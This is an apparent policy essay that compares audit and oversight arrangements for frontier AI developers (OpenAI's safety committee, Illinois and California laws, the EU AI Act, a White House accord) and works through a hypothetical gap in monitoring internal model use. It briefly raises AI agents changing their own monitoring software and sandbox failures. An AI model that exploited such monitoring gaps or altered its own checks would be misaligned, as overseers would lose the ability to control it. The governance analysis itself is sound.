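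The committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the reorganization, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about this in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, its requests for more information had delayed other models, and he had met no pushback. This is good evidence that people outside OpenAI's management can slow a release, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

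It is less clear that the committee sees enough to know when to intervene. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures before the Hugging Face attack. The committee may have help that outsiders don't know about, and OpenAI could easily settle that question by publishing the number of dedicated staff.

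The attorneys general have less direct control over safety. In California, senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a sale of control. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those changes. Neither agreement requires an outside safety auditor. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the California agreement, but a lawsuit would be a slow way to stop a dangerous experiment.

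The wording of the conditions is also open to dispute. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least one director besides Kolter who was not on the commercial company's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named one. Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board that month and is only an observer on the commercial board, appears to satisfy Delaware's version. California's refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

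### Illinois will require an audit

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), Illinois was the third American state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and it went further by requiring annual independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit rule from January 2028. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

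Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest". If Anthropic chose Accenture, which has a business promoting Claude, for this audit, Illinois might have to decide whether that business counts as a financial interest.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must then report whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and how it could improve. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people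 responsible have enough power to do their jobs.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The act entitles officials only to a redacted version, even on request, so they may be unable to check the evidence behind a disputed conclusion.

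The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or misleads the public about its compliance, but the act does not let the state suspend a model because of a bad audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. By the earlier deterrence calculation, a developer that gained $30 million from a violation would still profit after paying the maximum penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity may do more than the penalty to change a developer's behavior.

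### California will decide who is qualified

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations," which the agency recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also consult working groups on standards. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

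These laws could help distinguish competent auditors from incompetent ones, a task Illinois leaves largely to developers. But the summary of SB 813 mentions no duty for a developer to hire a verification organization or act on its findings. The state will have a list of qualified bodies, and for now a developer can decline to use them.

An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This presumption would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier. The summary of the final law does not include it.

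### Europe and the White House

The European Union comes closer to having a regulator with real power over a model. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations." NPR reports that the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. The two accounts are compatible because signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the act.

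The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. As adopted in 2024, the act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

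The Commission's authority also doesn't depend on an evaluator's contract. If a developer rejected an evaluator's finding, the evaluator would still need permission to pass on confidential evidence, but the Commission could demand that evidence from the developer once it knew what to ask for.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives no one the power to enforce an auditor's conclusions. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. NPR describes these steps as voluntary, though the accord may make it embarrassing for a company to refuse an audit.

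The table compares the American arrangements. "Open" marks points that the official summary of SB 813 and the press accounts of AB 1405 and the accord do not settle.

| | OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general | Illinois, from 2028 | California's two laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the auditor** | No outside safety auditor; the nonprofit's committee reviews safety | Developer | The state designates verification organizations; who hires them is open | Open |
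| **Who pays** | The commercial company provides resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | Developer, regardless of results | Open | Open |
| **What the auditor may see** | The committee's chair receives what the commercial board regularly receives, and any extra safety information it gets | All materials reasonably necessary | Open | Open |
| **Who receives the report** | The public receives a yearly report on OpenAI's mission | Developer, then the public and the state with redactions | Verification organizations report yearly to the state; who sees each audit is open | Open |
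| **What follows a bad one** | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The attorney general can seek a fine | Open | Nothing binding |

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

The consequences of an audit also depend on the question the auditor has to answer. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor 90% of the work its AI agents do internally. An auditor finds that it monitors 92%, so the developer has complied. But if the other 8% includes every change the agents make to the monitoring software, the promise was inadequate.

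Under the Illinois act, auditors mainly check compliance. The act requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and manages the risks of internal use, but it doesn't specify how strict any of these must be. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would then check compliance with the weaker version. The auditor must also assess internal controls, which gives it some room to criticize how the company is run, but it can't order stricter limits.

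OpenAI already separates its legal commitments from some of its voluntary ones. It explains how it meets legal requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework and sets out its own approach, which can go further, in its *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain calls the governance framework a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the *Preparedness Framework* covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the governance framework mostly covers models it releases.

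OpenAI may keep two documents simply because laws define risks differently from its researchers, but doing so could leave its more demanding promises outside the audit. Illinois limits this risk by requiring the audited framework to address internal use. The state could go further by asking auditors to list every public safety promise the company makes and identify those the audit excluded.

Audits in California might eventually show that a developer took too much risk even though it obeyed the law. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as either a check against state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard." The second kind could reveal excessive risk only if the state adopted a demanding standard and someone persuaded or required developers to meet it.

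### One disputed finding

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a developer's staff use an unreleased model to rewrite training software, and that none of the company's monitors cover this work. The developer replies that engineers review the software before it runs, so monitoring would add little. The evaluator has seen engineers approve changes too quickly to have read them and thinks the work should stop until a monitor is in place.

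Without an escalation procedure, the developer's answer is final. The evaluator can publish the disagreement if the contract allows it, but the developer may redact the details for security reasons. A responsible senior employee could order the monitoring, though they might report to the same executive who wants the software finished.

At OpenAI, the finding could go to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release under the agreements with the attorneys general, but that power may not apply to this model because it is in internal use. The committee could still require safeguards, because it oversees the development of models as well as their deployment. OpenAI could not use shareholders' profits to justify the unmonitored work, but it could argue that faster research serves its mission. The committee's part-time members would then have to settle a technical dispute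 between the evaluator and OpenAI's engineers, and they would need someone working for them to review the approvals.

If the California attorney general's office knew about the gap, it could ask OpenAI's executives about it at a quarterly meeting. But neither state's agreement gives an evaluator a way to report it. A disagreement about monitoring might not breach either agreement, so a lawsuit could easily fail.

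In Illinois, the result would depend on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised to monitor all internal use of unreleased models, an auditor could report a material deviation and the attorney general could seek a fine. If it promised to monitor only "high-risk" uses, it could argue that this use was low-risk. The auditor also might not arrive for months. The developer would not have to report the gap under the state's 72-hour rule for critical safety incidents, because the gap has not yet hurt anyone.

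Illinois law could still help the evaluator. The act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. Once an evaluator has documented the gap in monitoring, the developer would struggle to defend a public claim that it monitors all internal work. A written finding can therefore make it legally riskier for the developer to ignore the problem, even when the evaluator cannot order it to act.

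A developer's employee who agreed with the evaluator might have more legal protection than the evaluator. The act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the state. It does not clearly protect an evaluator employed by another organization. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessment contracts preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation.

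In California, a verification organization could eventually examine the same gap, but only if someone engaged it. The European Commission could demand records and order safeguards if the AI Act covered the model. The act mainly governs models on the European market, so it is less certain to cover a model used only inside the company. The accord would not oblige the developer to act on this gap.

### Should a partner be able to stop the work?

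Several of these routes might eventually lead to monitoring, but none lets the evaluator pause the disputed work while others decide. A developer could grant that power by contract, but there are serious objections.

The first concern is that an evaluator who misunderstood the software could interrupt valuable research, and a rival might gain from the delay. Temporary holds would limit the damage. Suppose the evaluator disputes 20 uses of a model each year and is wrong about five. Suppose also that each hold covers only the disputed use and expires after three days unless the board's committee extends it. Without extensions, the five mistakes would delay work by at most 15 days in total, spread over five projects. OpenAI's Control Room can already withdraw permission from a single research job, so a hold need not stop other jobs.

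A short hold works less well just before a launch, when three days can matter a lot. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, which leaves little time to resolve a dispute. The developer could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator start earlier.

Holding an evaluator accountable is harder, because it does not answer to the public or pay for the research it interrupts. It might stop work to win attention, or avoid using its power in order to be invited back. Executives could also become less careful if they expected the evaluator to catch their mistakes. A contract could list the permitted grounds for a hold, require written reasons, and require the board to review each decision afterwards. The developer would remain responsible for safety whether or not the evaluator objected.

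These rules would not make the evaluator democratically accountable, but the developer's executives aren't either, and they have a larger financial interest in the decision. A government's authority to order a stop would have a stronger claim to legitimacy, because officials act under a law and a court can review what they do. However, officials would usually know less about the developer's systems and take longer to act.

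Partners may also lack the expertise to know when to halt a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would rely on methods that do not yet exist. Redwood's Alex Mallen told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. An evaluator who halted a model because of such results could easily be wrong.

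This is a good argument against letting a partner veto any release it considers too risky, but a weaker one against holding a release because of facts that people can check. An evaluator can establish that a monitor is switched off or that a required test never happened without predicting a catastrophe. The authority to stop a release could begin with a short list of such conditions. The board or a regulator would keep the harder decisions about how much risk to accept.

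Developers might refuse to grant even this much. Kokotajlo told NPR that only legal mandates would change the balance of power between evaluators and companies. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf, and the company's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists independent audits among the essential elements of state law. An annual audit takes much less control away from a developer than a hold on its research would, so a developer's support for audits is weak evidence that it would accept a hold.
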